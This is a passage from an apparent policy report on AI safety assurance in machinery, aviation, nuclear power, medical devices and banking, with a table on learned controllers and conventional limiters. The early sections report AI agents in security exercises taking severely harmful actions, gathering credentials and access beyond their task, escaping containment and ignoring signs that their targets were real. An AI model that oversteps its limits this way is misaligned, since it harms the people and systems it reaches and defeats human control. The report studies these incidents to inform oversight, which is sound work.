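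These results are good evidence that ordinary products are much safer than the tested systems. But they come from the company whose safeguards they favour, and a factor of 100 is less reassuring for a product that performs millions of tasks. The set-up also can't explain why models behaved differently under similar conditions. In Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic was unsure how far these rates apply outside a simulation, but the gap suggests that training makes a difference.

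The last disagreement is about the models' aims. Crisanto and colleagues at the Bank for International Settlements, which is owned by central banks, think the danger is that a model pursues a narrow task in harmful ways when it has enough time, computing power and access. They do not see the OpenAI incident as a sign that models develop malicious objectives on their own. Anthropic judged its models' conduct to be misaligned, meaning that it departed from what the company wanted.

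These positions are compatible, because a model can disregard the harm it causes without wanting to cause any. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned exercise. The models trained on insecure code, by contrast, gave hostile answers on subjects unrelated to programming. In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, Schneier (2026) calls the conduct in AISI's tests "genie behavior", apparently after the genie in stories who grants a wish exactly as stated.

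The Hugging Face case fits this description less well than the others. Crisanto and colleagues attribute it to a single agent pursuing its task, but METR found hundreds of agents, and OpenAI says that some had stopped thinking about their own exercise. They were collecting access and credentials because these might be useful to the group. The case shows that an agent can take on new goals from other agents while it works, which an assessment of one agent working alone would miss. It is not evidence of malice, because the agents' shared purpose still came from the exercise they had been set.

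Broken and impossible tasks also occur outside security tests. If a hospital asks an agent to fill every shift but has too few nurses, the agent cannot do so within the rules. It needs a way to report this and stop, which the early version of Opus 4.6 apparently lacked. During training, OpenAI now rewards its models for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely.

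## Safety assessment where functions are fixed in advance: machinery, aviation and nuclear power

Engineers who assess a machine, an aircraft or a nuclear plant first write down what it is supposed to do, and the rest of the assessment depends on that description. An AI system can undermine the description by having an ability its makers missed, or by pursuing its task in a way they would have forbidden.

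### Where an unplanned capability escapes

To assess a crane that runs along a rail in a radioactive waste store, for example, engineers first state its function, which is to carry containers from a hatch to a storage bay, and its operating limits, such as a maximum load of two tonnes. They then list the hazards. One common technique is the hazard and operability study, in which they apply guide words such as "no", "more" and "reverse" to each thing the crane is meant to do. They might apply "more" to its speed and find that it could hit the fence at the end of the rail, or apply "no" to its grip and find that it could drop a container.

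Each hazard leads to a requirement, for example that the crane must always be able to stop before it reaches the fence. The engineers test the crane against these requirements and write a *safety case*, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. They then freeze the design so the crane in use stays the same as the one they tested.

Assessors miss an unplanned capability at the first step because it is not among the stated functions. They do not apply the guide words to it, so they record no hazard, set no requirement and specify no test for it. The safety case can be correct about every listed hazard and still omit the capability, and freezing the design leaves it in place.

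Developers of conventional aircraft software can partly check for unplanned functions by tracing their code back to requirements and measuring which parts of it their tests run. A function that nobody asked for tends to show up as code without a requirement. This doesn't work for a neural network, because its abilities are spread across its weights and don't correspond to separate lines of code.

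Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), which the British consultancy wrote for the UK's nuclear regulator, describes the same problem. The written requirement for a trained model may be as general as "identify humans in an image", and the training data act as the real specification. Adelard points out that if engineers could state the right output for every input, they could probably build the function without AI. More testing does not make up for the lack of a detailed specification, because a trained model can behave well on two similar inputs and badly on one between them.

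How serious the problem is depends on what the model can output. A model that can only label an X-ray "cleared" or "defective" may rely on the wrong clues, but it cannot break into a network, whereas a language model with access to tools can do far more than its description suggests. Staff can also make a harmless unexpected capability hazardous by the way they use it. Adelard warns that people who overestimate an AI system may start using it for work that nobody has assessed. This is easy to imagine once they discover that the system can do something useful outside its description.

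### Machinery and the meaning of "self-evolving"

The EU's Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) replaces a 2006 directive that did not mention machine learning. It applies from 20 January 2027, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*.

The regulation requires an independent organisation, called a notified body, to assess any safety component that uses machine learning, has fully or partially "self-evolving behaviour" and performs a safety function. The same rule applies to a system of this kind built into a machine. For many other products, the manufacturer can do the assessment itself if it follows recognised standards.

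Control systems with self-evolving behaviour must also keep the machine within its defined task and movement space. They must allow data about safety-related decisions to be recorded, and the manufacturer must keep the data for a year in case an authority asks for proof that the machine complies. It must be possible to correct the machine at any time.

The rule about movement space is well suited to unplanned capabilities because a manufacturer can meet it by physically restricting the machine, without knowing everything the software could do. The regulation's rule on hazard analysis is weaker. It requires manufacturers to consider hazards that may arise later from an "intended evolution" of the machine's behaviour, if they are foreseeable when the machine goes on sale, but an unplanned capability is unintended and often unforeseen.

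The regulation does not define "self-evolving", and it is unclear whether the term covers a model that learned during development but has fixed weights in use. Intertek (2025), a testing and certification company, argues that it does because the unpredictability that worries regulators comes from how such systems acquire their behaviour, whether or not they continue to learn. On this reading, a fixed neural network that detects faults in factory equipment would count because it responds to patterns its makers never programmed.

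On the narrower reading, only a system that changes during use is self-evolving. This fits the ordinary meaning of the words and the rule on hazard analysis, which concerns changes over the machine's life. It also matches the EU AI Act's use of "adaptiveness" for learning after release. But the category would then cover very few products, since Intertek notes that only a small share of deployed AI keeps learning, and lawmakers may not have meant to create a special procedure for so few.

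Intertek cites no ruling or official guidance that settles the question, and it would gain business if more products needed outside assessment. Still, its argument about risk is sound. A frozen model can have an ability that nobody has noticed, as PaLM's ability in Bengali showed. On the narrower reading, a manufacturer could avoid the special procedure by switching off learning before sale, but that would not reveal what the model had already learned.

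EU lawmakers have also stopped most of the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems from applying directly to machinery (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*). Instead, the European Commission must add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation that apply by 2 August 2028, including the AI Act's duties to monitor products after sale and report serious incidents. Manufacturers will therefore work under the Machinery Regulation without these additions for up to a year and a half.

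### Aviation

In aviation, the worst failures must usually be "extremely improbable", which means less than once in a billion hours of operation, according to 120magl's *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, an article on a drone-regulation site. A billion hours is about 114,000 years, so testing alone cannot show that an aircraft meets this standard. Aircraft makers therefore also rely on disciplined development, backup equipment and tracing each function to a requirement.

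The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which certifies aircraft in the EU, proposes *learning assurance* where tracing is impossible. Conventional development follows a V-shaped process, with requirements down one side and the matching tests up the other. EASA adds a second V for learning. Developers define the conditions the model must handle, collect data that represent them, train the model and check it on situations absent from the training data. They then install the trained model in the aircraft's equipment and test it again there.

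The definition of those conditions, called the operational domain, partly replaces a full specification. mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on EASA's latest guidance, reports that the agency calls the domain a "proxy" for traceability. Engineers cannot trace an output to a rule, but they can show that it occurred under conditions they had declared and tested.

For example, *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, 2026) gives such a definition for PYCASX, a collision-avoidance system that uses neural networks for compression. Networks of this kind typically replace a large table of recommended manoeuvres, so engineers can describe the domain using variables such as the distance and speed of another aircraft, and compare the network's advice with the table. Few AI systems have a reference answer for so many situations.

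An operational domain limits the situations in which people use a model, but not what the model can do in them. This matters little for PYCASX, which can only recommend a manoeuvre. A language model's domain might be "questions from maintenance staff", but one of those questions could still bring out an ability that nobody tested.

In its March 2024 guidance, EASA acknowledged that developers may never fully open the "AI black box", and it limited how critical the first applications could be. Aviation grades software components from A, where an error could contribute to a catastrophe, down to E. EASA said it would initially accept models trained on labelled examples only below level B, and models trained without labels only at level D.

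In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the AI Act. They cover systems that assist people or work with them under human oversight. According to 120magl, they exclude systems whose failure could be catastrophic and systems that keep learning in service (online learning). An aviation standards committee had also postponed online learning. According to GlobalSpec (2021), it started with systems that may collect data in flight but learn only in a separate development environment. Any retrained model then goes into service as a new version.

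EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to build these specifications into the rules for particular areas of aviation, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. A summary that EASA (2026) presented in September lists the first proposal among recent work but not the second. In the same summary, EASA advises aviation authorities to ask what a system should not be used for and how its operator will detect unexpected behaviour in service.

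In June 2026, EASA published a draft extension of its guidance to cover reinforcement learning and advanced automation, including operations in which no human is present. Comments closed in August. According to mefby, the draft would allow ready-made models, including language models, but would strictly limit how critical their functions could be. It excludes artificial general intelligence, meaning a system that could do almost any task, on the grounds that no one can certify such a system at present.

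Aviation keeps learned components away from the most dangerous functions and stops them learning in flight, but it does not claim to have solved the problem of unplanned capabilities. The draft may relax the first precaution slightly, since mefby reports that a system with a proven overall safety benefit could qualify for an assurance level one step lower, though never where a failure could be catastrophic.

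### Nuclear power

The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) mostly sets goals and leaves operators to show how they will meet them. In its safety case, an operator must show that it has reduced risks as far as is reasonably practicable. This approach allows for new technology, but an operator using AI still has to find convincing evidence that it has met that standard.

ONR began by having Adelard compare its safety principles with machine learning. According to ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026), the comparison, published in 2021, found that the principles still applied but the guidance on using them needed interpretation and additional reasoning. This division is sensible because engineers can follow a principle such as "understand how the system can fail" for a neural network, even where it makes no sense to use a method that assumes they can list every failure.

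In 2024, the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation and its American and Canadian counterparts jointly recommended building on existing engineering principles and paying attention to human factors, the design of the whole system, its management over time and the documents that support the safety argument. They also sorted applications by how independently the AI acts and how much harm its failure could do. A system can move to a more dangerous category without any change to its software, for instance if staff stop checking its advice before following it.

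ONR has also tried out safety arguments in a *regulatory sandbox*, where regulators and companies work through a proposed use before anyone applies for approval. It piloted the process on two uses of AI in 2023. The latest project ran for seven months until March 2026 and covered weld inspection and the handling of nuclear waste. Each model performed a single task and had fixed weights. The participants drafted mock safety cases around three claims: that the requirements are well enough defined, that the system meets them at the start, and that it will continue to meet them.

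In the weld project, one model searches X-ray images for defects and a second classifies them by whether they need action. The target is to detect at least 90% of the serious defects, with 95% confidence. A team could demonstrate this with as few as 29 examples if the model detected every one, because a model with a true detection rate of only 90% would have a 0.9<sup>29</sup> chance of doing so, or just under 5%. But the examples have to represent the defects that occur in practice, and such defects are scarce because nuclear welds are made to a high standard.

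Even a model that meets the target needs other safeguards. A human radiographer would review every image the AI flagged as showing a serious defect, but only a sample of those it cleared. Suppose 1,000 images include 20 serious defects and the AI finds 18. If the radiographer rechecks one in 20 cleared images, each of the two missed defects has only a 5% chance of being rechecked. The developers left images of sound welds out of both training and testing, so the tests could not show how often the models would raise false alarms.

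One of the waste projects uses AI to pick out particular items for separate disposal. The AI finds about 80% of them, and a conventional radiation detector then checks the items it has picked, which catches any picked by mistake. If the detector checks only these items, it won't catch the ones the AI misses. The existing manual process has made no disposal errors, and the developers want to match that record while working faster.

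ONR found no fundamental reason such uses would be incompatible with existing regulation. It warned, however, that AI can fail less predictably than traditional software, and that a risk assessment has no clear reference point when the requirements are incomplete. An operator that wants to use a model for a new purpose would have to reassess it. The findings are not a formal regulatory position, and they provide little evidence about general-purpose models because the project covered only narrow ones.

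In ONR's second research project, completed in 2026, Adelard found no suitable way to assure an AI component whose failure would have serious consequences. It also considered it infeasible in most cases to assure a model that learns during use, because the operator would have to show that every possible change was safe. But it concluded that AI could be useful in many nuclear applications if conventional technology protected against its failures.

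Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026) describes a project in which experts from several countries drafted a mock safety case for AI that monitors a nuclear plant in real time. The International Atomic Energy Agency is preparing a document on AI safety and security.

### A learned controller with a conventional limiter

The waste-store crane shows how conventional protection can work. Suppose its owners replace the controller with a model trained by reinforcement learning to move as many containers per hour as possible. The model chooses a speed ten times a second. Before the command reaches the motor, a short conventional program, the limiter, calculates the highest speed from which the crane can still stop before the fence:

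*v*<sub>max</sub> = √(2 × *a* × *d*)

Here *d* is the distance to the fence in metres, and *a* is how quickly the brakes slow the crane. If the brakes slow the crane by 0.5 metres per second every second, the highest safe speed is 2 metres per second at a distance of 4 metres, and 1 metre per second at a distance of 1 metre. If the model outputs a speed of 3 metres per second when the fence is 1 metre away, the limiter sends the motor a speed of 1 metre per second instead. A real limiter would also allow for reaction time, since a crane moving at 2 metres per second covers 20 centimetres in a tenth of a second.

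Engineers can inspect the limiter line by line and test it thoroughly. The claim that the crane will not hit the fence then depends on the limiter, the brakes and the position sensor, and nobody has to understand the model. The limiter also protects against behaviour that nobody foresaw. For example, the model might learn in a simulator to bump the fence because this quickly stops a load from swinging, but the limiter would stop the crane before it reached the fence.

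| Unplanned behaviour | Does the limiter stop it? |
|---|---|
| The model drives at the fence to save time | Yes, because the limiter caps the speed whatever the reason for the command |
| The model puts a container in the wrong bay | No, because each movement is within the speed limit |
| The model makes the load swing over the fence | No, because the limiter tracks the crane and not the load |
| The model refuses to move a container away from a fire | No, because the limiter can only reduce movement |
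| An agent with network access changes the limiter's settings | No, unless the limiter is on separate equipment that the agent cannot alter |

The swinging load shows how commands that are safe individually can be dangerous in combination. A load on a 4-metre cable takes about four seconds to swing out and back. If the crane moves gently back and forth at that rhythm, each movement adds to the swing. The engineers could add a sensor and a second limiter for the load, but they would first have to recognise the hazard.

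A limiter therefore still requires a list of physical harms to prevent. Engineers already know how to write such a list, and it is usually much shorter than a list of everything a model might be able to do. ECSS's *Machine Learning Handbook* (2024), written for European space projects, includes a similar arrangement called a safety cage. It distinguishes warning states from catastrophic ones, so the protective system has a chance to act early.

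The arrangement also has drawbacks. A limiter that kept the crane at walking pace would be safe but might remove the reason for using AI. Adelard notes that an autonomous system may begin a good plan with moves so unusual that automatic monitoring stops it. A limiter also works best where stopping is safe. An aircraft can't stop in flight, so its backup has to be able to fly it.

### Safety cases for general-purpose models

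The classical method begins by stating a system's function, but a general-purpose model has no single function to state. Customers choose its uses after the developer has sold it, and they may connect it to tools the developer has never seen. A complete hazard list would have to cover every combination of use and tool, as well as abilities that nobody has found yet.

Some AI researchers reply that a safety case can start from the harm instead. A developer names the outcomes it must prevent, such as a major cyberattack, then argues that its model will not cause them. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sets out four kinds of argument. The developer can try to show that the model is unable to cause the harm, that outside controls would stop it, or that it would behave well even though it could cause harm. For future systems, the developer might also rely on the judgement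 of other AI systems that had earned people's trust.

*Safety Case Template for Frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) applies the argument from inability to hacking. Developers identify the ways a model could help an attacker, then build proxy tests for each. If the model fails the tests even after strong elicitation, that is evidence that it cannot provide serious help. The developers do not need to list its other abilities.

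The argument that a model lacks a dangerous capability depends on how thoroughly testers try to elicit it. With a smaller token budget, they would have missed Mythos Preview's success on AISI's simulated corporate network. Leading models have since become good at hacking, so their developers can no longer claim inability and have to rely on controls or on the model's conduct. The break-ins of July 2026 weakened the case for both, because the controls failed to contain the agents and some agents ignored evidence that their targets were real.

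Starting from the harm is still the better approach for a general-purpose model, and it works best when the operator narrows the setting. A power station that uses a language model to summarise maintenance records could assume that the model can do anything its connections allow. If the model can only display text on one screen and has no network access, the safety case depends on what staff do with the text, not on whether the model can hack. A wrong summary could lead staff to leave a faulty valve in service, so the station would need to check the valve separately before anyone relied on it.

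## Approving change in advance: medical devices and bank models

Freezing a design keeps the product the same as the one regulators assessed, but it also prevents improvements. A model that checks X-rays for misplaced feeding tubes will probably get better if its maker retrains it on more X-rays, but requiring a full new approval for each version would delay the benefit. Some medical regulators therefore approve certain changes in advance. Banks, by contrast, can change their lending and trading models whenever they like, but supervisors expect them to keep checking that the models work.

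### The three parts of a change control plan

In the US, manufacturers of many medical devices need permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before they sell a device, and again before they make a change that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. Since a law passed in December 2022, a manufacturer can submit a *predetermined change control plan* along with the device. If the FDA authorises both, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without applying again.

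FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides the plan into three documents. The *description of modifications* lists each change and the reason for it. It also covers how often the device will change, whether software will make the changes automatically, and whether every hospital will get the same version. FDA advises manufacturers to list only a few specific changes that they can test. Suitable changes include higher accuracy after retraining, compatibility with another make of scanner, and better results for a patient group that previously had little data. Every change must keep the device within its intended use.

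The *modification protocol* explains how the manufacturer will collect new data, retrain the model, test it and release it. The manufacturer sets the pass marks in advance and keeps the test data away from the people and programs that do the training. If the new version fails, the manufacturer records the failure and does not release that version. FDA allows a repeat test when the cause of the failure was unrelated to the plan. That exception needs careful policing, because a manufacturer that repeats a test often enough will eventually pass by luck.

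The *impact assessment* sets out the benefits and risks of each change, how one change could affect another, and the combined effect of all the changes. In a webinar on the guidance, the FDA officials Paulsen, Jacobs and Adebowale (2025) stressed that this is separate from the ordinary risk assessment of the device, and added that the plans are optional.

The FDA wants manufacturers to compare each new version of a device with the original as well as with the previous version. Otherwise, ten updates that each lost one percentage point could lower a device's accuracy from 95% to 85% without failing any comparison.

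A device that departs from its authorised plan generally counts as "adulterated" and "misbranded" under US law, which allows FDA to seize it or ask a court to stop its sale. FDA issued a new version of the guidance in August 2025. It includes example scenarios and a flowchart for deciding when a change needs a new application, according to *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025).

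### An X-ray reader, retrained twice

One scenario in the 2024 version concerns software that reads hospital patients' chest X-rays and moves those with a probable misplaced feeding tube up the radiologist's queue. The software's plan allows the manufacturer to retrain the model to find more misplaced tubes, and to make it work with more X-ray machines.

FDA leaves the figures blank. Suppose the original model finds 85% of misplaced tubes, and the plan allows a new version only if the manufacturer can show, with 95% confidence, that it finds more than 90%. The manufacturer retrains the model and tests it on 400 new X-rays that show misplaced tubes. It finds 372 of them, or 93%. The margin of error is about

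1.96 × √(0.93 × 0.07 / 400) = 0.025

or 2.5 percentage points. The true rate therefore probably lies between 90.5% and 95.5%, and the new version passes. If the manufacturer had used only 100 X-rays and the model had found 93, the margin would have been 5 points and the version would have failed. The manufacturer also has to check for false alarms, since software that flagged every X-ray would find every misplaced tube and be useless for sorting a queue.

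In FDA's second scenario, the manufacturer uses the same images to train the software to recognise pneumothorax, which is air trapped around a lung. The new function is as accurate as the old one, but the manufacturer still has to apply again because the function is not in the plan and could significantly affect safety. FDA could not learn from the accuracy figures alone, for instance, what happens to a patient with a collapsed lung whose X-ray the software leaves at the back of the queue.

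### An ability that no plan can list

The manufacturer in that scenario set out to detect pneumothorax, but another of FDA's examples is closer to an unplanned capability. Software in an intensive care unit monitors patients' heart signals, blood pressure and oxygen levels, and sounds an alarm when a patient starts to become unstable. The manufacturer retrains the model to catch more of these cases. The model's sensitivity and false alarm rate stay the same, but the manufacturer notices that it can now predict instability before it begins.

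The manufacturer wants to advertise this ability, but it first needs a new authorisation because the plan contains no method for testing predictions about a patient's future condition.

This is a sensible result, but it depends on the manufacturer noticing the ability and wanting to sell it. The planned tests measure alarms at the onset of instability, so they could easily miss the ability to predict it, or count some early warnings as false alarms. A manufacturer that noticed the ability but did not want to advertise it might see no reason to apply. The ability could still affect patients, because some nurses might wait before responding if they learned that the alarm often sounds early.

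Manufacturers cannot solve this by adding unplanned capabilities to the plan. Each entry must specify a change, a test for it and a pass mark, and a manufacturer can supply none of these for an ability it has not imagined. FDA could not assess an entry such as "any new diagnostic ability".

The manufacturer could instead plan to test every new version on a fixed set of tasks outside the device's purpose, and investigate any large difference from the previous version. These tests would find only abilities that the chosen tasks happen to bring out, but they are easy to repeat. The manufacturer could also restrict the device's output. If an X-ray sorter can only move an image up a queue, a new ability would have few ways to affect what the sorter does. For devices that update themselves automatically, FDA suggests limiting the range of updates.

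A change control plan also does not cover abilities discovered in a device that hasn't changed. Google's PaLM translated Bengali much better after researchers changed how they wrote one word of the prompt. Similarly, a doctor who finds a better way to question a medical chatbot has not modified it, so the manufacturer would not have to run new tests.

### Devices built on general language models

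Earlier FDA policy on AI mostly concerned software for narrow tasks, such as the X-ray sorter. A device built on a general language model can accept almost any question, carry out several subtasks and give different answers to similar prompts, as Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) explains. FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside advisers, discussed such devices in November 2024, and in November 2025 it considered their use in mental health, including a hypothetical prescription chatbot for adults with depression.

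FDA has not yet settled on a policy. In August 2026, FDA (2026) asked for comments on a discussion paper about how to assess the risks of these devices, evaluate them before sale and monitor them afterwards. The paper contains 26 questions, some about agents. It is not even draft guidance, according to *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026).

Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach* (2026) describes two of FDA's proposals. FDA would base its requirements on how much clinical harm a device could do and how independently it acts. It would also consider a "competency assessment" modelled on doctors' training, in which the manufacturer first tests the device without patients and then confirms the results in clinical use.

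Medical examiners test students on a sample of the tasks a doctor might perform and trust that those who pass can handle similar cases. That trust is less justified for AI. The models in Qu's experiment, for instance, had mastered two skills separately but could not combine them. Unlike a doctor's, an AI system's abilities can also change overnight when a supplier installs a new version.

In the paper, FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before approval and rely more on monitoring afterwards, according to Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026). There is a good argument for doing so, since no test before sale can reveal everything a general model can do. But the first patients would then bear more of the risk, so the change is worthwhile only if monitoring would catch problems quickly.

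*How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that patients, doctors and companies sent FDA hundreds of comments. Groups representing healthcare providers want technology companies to be responsible for the safety of generative AI devices, arguing that the makers are best placed to evaluate them (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). In the US, FDA regulates products, while the states license doctors. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some legal experts question FDA's authority over devices that can do a doctor's job.

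The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency has been testing its approach since 2024 in a regulatory sandbox called AI Airlock. The first group of products included software that uses a language model to answer questions based on clinical guidelines, and a service that monitors AI hospitals already use for loss of accuracy.

### Substantial modification under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act contains a shorter version of the same idea. A high-risk AI system that undergoes a "substantial modification" needs a new conformity assessment, the check that it meets the Act's requirements. Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change after sale that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment, and that either affects compliance with those requirements or alters the system's intended purpose.

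Article 43(4) makes an exception for systems that continue to learn after sale. Changes to such a system do not count as substantial if the provider had already determined them at the time of the first assessment and recorded them in the technical documentation.

If the X-ray reader were on sale in the EU and its provider added pneumothorax detection, the intended purpose would change and the provider would need a new assessment. An unplanned capability is harder to classify. If retraining gives the software an ability that nobody asked for, but the provider continues to sell it for feeding tubes, the intended purpose stays the same. The retraining is then substantial only if it affects compliance, for example by making the device less accurate or harder for staff to oversee. If the ability already existed at the first assessment and someone discovers it later, the system has not changed.

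The FDA's plans have the same limit. Both arrangements depend on a change to the product or to its maker's claimed use, but people may discover an ability the product already had when neither has changed.

### When the supplier changes the model

Suppose a company sells a device that summarises patients' notes, and rents the language model inside it from an AI supplier. If the supplier replaces the model, the device may start leaving out allergies or offering diagnoses, even though the device company has changed nothing.

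The device company could try to cover this in its change control plan by listing a move to the supplier's next model and writing the tests and pass marks in advance. But it would struggle with the rest of the protocol, because FDA expects a description of the training data and retraining method, and only the supplier has that information. The supplier would also have to keep the old model running until the device company had finished its tests.

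FDA's discussion paper suggests the *master file* as a partial remedy. A supplier would give FDA confidential information about its model, which device companies could refer to in their own applications. According to Applied Clinical Trials (2026), such a file would not authorise the model for any medical use, and each device company would still have to show independently that its product was safe and effective. Katten adds that monitoring after sale may have to cover the supplier's model as well as the device company's own.

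This leaves legal responsibility with the device company, which knows less about the model than the supplier does. The reason is that the device company chose the medical use and can test the finished product for it, whereas the supplier may have thousands of customers and may not know that one of them uses the model to summarise hospital notes. But the arrangement is fair only if the device company can refuse or delay an update. It can ask for a contract that fixes the version, requires notice of changes and allows time for testing, though a small company may not have the bargaining power to get one.

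Under the EU AI Act, a third party that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the provider's duties. A supplier that replaces the model inside a medical device could arguably fall under this rule. The Act also requires the provider of a high-risk system and its component suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs.

The unclear legal boundary between model and system adds to the difficulty. Under the definition Sun and colleagues propose, updating the weights changes the model, while adding a filter changes the system. This would help identify who made a change, but it would not settle who has to retest the device, since either change can alter what a doctor sees.

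Regulators can also act on the wrong part of an AI system. Sun and colleagues describe how Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT in 2023 over the personal data OpenAI had used to train the model behind it. The authority allowed the service to return after OpenAI told users more about how it used data, although the disputed data may still have influenced the model's weights.

Learning during use would complicate matters further, because customers would also change the model. In Wilf-Townsend's example of the insurance agent and the discriminating model, a software company had adapted the model for insurers. The agent caused the problem, but did not intend it and probably could not have detected it. The software company chose to sell the model in a trade with known risks of discrimination. The original developer knows the most about the model but no longer controls what it learns.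 Wilf-Townsend does not say which of them should be responsible. He expects regulators to face pressure either to check each customer's copy, which could intrude on privacy, or to restrict how developers let their models change.

### How banks manage model risk

Bank supervisors use "model" to mean a method that turns data into estimates, whether or not it involves AI, such as a formula that predicts which borrowers will fail to repay. *Model risk* is the danger that a bank loses money or makes bad decisions because a model is wrong or misused.

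The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which both supervise US banks, issued joint guidance on bank models in 2011. They expected a bank to keep an inventory of its models, have each one validated by people who had not built it and had no stake in the result, and then review every model at least once a year. The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority set out similar expectations in 2023 under five principles. Banks should identify their models and rank them by risk, put senior people in charge, develop and use the models soundly, validate them independently, and have measures ready for when a model performs badly.

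Much of this work consists of comparing a model's predictions with what happened. If a model predicts that 2% of 10,000 borrowers will default within a year, the bank should see about 200 defaults. Chance would rarely move the total by more than about 30 in either direction if borrowers defaulted independently, so 300 defaults would then be strong evidence that something was wrong. But borrowers often default together in a recession, so after waiting a year for the result, the bank would still have to work out whether the model or the economy had changed.

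On 17 April 2026, the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced the 2011 guidance. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps the inventory, validation and continuing review, but gives banks more discretion. How often a bank reviews a model now depends on the risk. Validators still need enough independence to be objective, but the quality of their work matters more than their place in the organisation. The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, but they can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or a breach of the law.

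The revision covers conventional AI, such as a neural network that scores loan applications, but excludes generative AI and agents, which the agencies call "novel and rapidly evolving". So each bank has to decide for itself how to control them. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) promised a request for information about banks' use of AI, including generative AI and agents. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026) objects that, for now, bankers have to sort out many of the problems themselves.

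The exclusion has a practical defence. A language model that drafts a letter to a customer produces no estimate to compare with later events, so much of the established method would not apply. But the guidance now omits the systems most likely to have unplanned abilities.

Some of the principles would still be useful for them. The agencies advise extra analysis when a bank uses a model beyond its original purpose. Staff might use an assistant this way after discovering that it can do something new. The agencies also expect a bank to validate models it buys, even when the seller keeps the code and data secret, and to consider what happens if several of its models rely on the same data or method. If a bank has ten assistants built on one language model, a single update could change all ten.

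### Validating an agent whose task is open-ended

On the day the US agencies published their revision, researchers at the Alan Turing Institute held a workshop in London's financial sector with the UK's Financial Conduct Authority. More than 30 people from banks, insurers and regulators took part. Goel's *Evaluating Emerging AI Systems in Financial Services* summarises the discussion without naming the speakers.

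According to the participants, most agents that banks now use have limited freedom and do fairly low-risk work, but with less human supervision than before. The models have also improved, so validators now spend less time on obvious failures and more on subtle weaknesses.

Three current and former heads of model risk management at large financial firms said that nobody can test an agent by trying every use. An agent that chooses one of five actions at each of ten steps can take 5<sup>10</sup> routes through a single task, or nearly 10 million. Testing them all at one per second would take 113 days for a single version of the customer's request.

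Marking the tests is difficult too. People can't write or review enough cases, and they often disagree. A second language model can judge whether a summary is accurate, but the panel thought it much less suitable for judging an agent's decisions and logic. The panel preferred testing for the worst outcomes to relying on a good average score, since in some settings even a 5% error rate is too high.

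One proposal at the workshop was to govern agents by what they can do instead of by their jobs. A bank might put the same limits on every agent that can send money, whether it handles refunds or pays suppliers. Participants said an agent's uses can shift after it goes into service, so this approach suits open-ended work better than a list of approved uses. But the audience asked what counts as a capability, and an unplanned one would be missing from the bank's list until somebody found it. Permissions are easier to list, because a bank can establish that an agent has no access to the payment system without knowing everything the agent could do with that access.

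Some participants favoured starting with tight restrictions and relaxing them as confidence grows. They also warned that slow testing may lead staff to bypass the validators.

Agents from outside suppliers are the hardest to validate. If the supplier doesn't share the agent's intermediate steps, the bank may see only its inputs and outputs. Participants said banks often have little information about such products and little leverage over the companies that sell them. They agreed that people remain accountable for what an agent does, but found it harder to say which person or supplier is accountable.

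Goel's summary is one author's account of a private discussion and contains no test results. Still, many of the participants approve or reject these systems as part of their jobs, and even they did not agree on how much testing is enough.

### Who has to notice a change, and what then stops

| | Medical device with a US change control plan | Bank model under the 2026 US guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to notice? | The manufacturer | The bank |
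| How soon? | Before it releases a planned update, and afterwards through its own monitoring | At intervals that the bank sets according to the risk |
| What then stops? | A failed update stays unreleased, and a significant change outside the plan waits for FDA | Nothing automatically, since the bank decides whether to adjust, restrict or rebuild the model |
| Does it cover general language models? | FDA is still deciding how to assess them | No |

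The medical rules are much stronger at release. A manufacturer that wants to add pneumothorax detection has to wait for approval, however good its results are. A bank can start using a new model before validation is complete if the business need is urgent. In that case, the US agencies advise the bank to limit the model's use or monitor it more closely.

Once a product is in use, banks have an advantage over medical device manufacturers because they use the models they are responsible for. If a clerk notices that an AI agent has begun to offer customers refunds, the bank can switch it off the same day. A medical device's users work for the hospital, so if a nurse notices that an alarm has started to sound early, the manufacturer may not find out unless the hospital tells it.

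## Cybersecurity of banks and infrastructure when models gain hacking skill

An AI model's hacking skill can endanger a bank that has never used the model. An attacker with access to the model can use it against any bank whose software has a flaw the model can exploit. Safety assessments and change control plans don't address this risk, because they cover the products a firm buys or sells. When Mythos Preview proved able to write exploits for major software, the risk rose even for firms whose own AI systems had passed every test.

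### How the risk reaches firms that never bought the model

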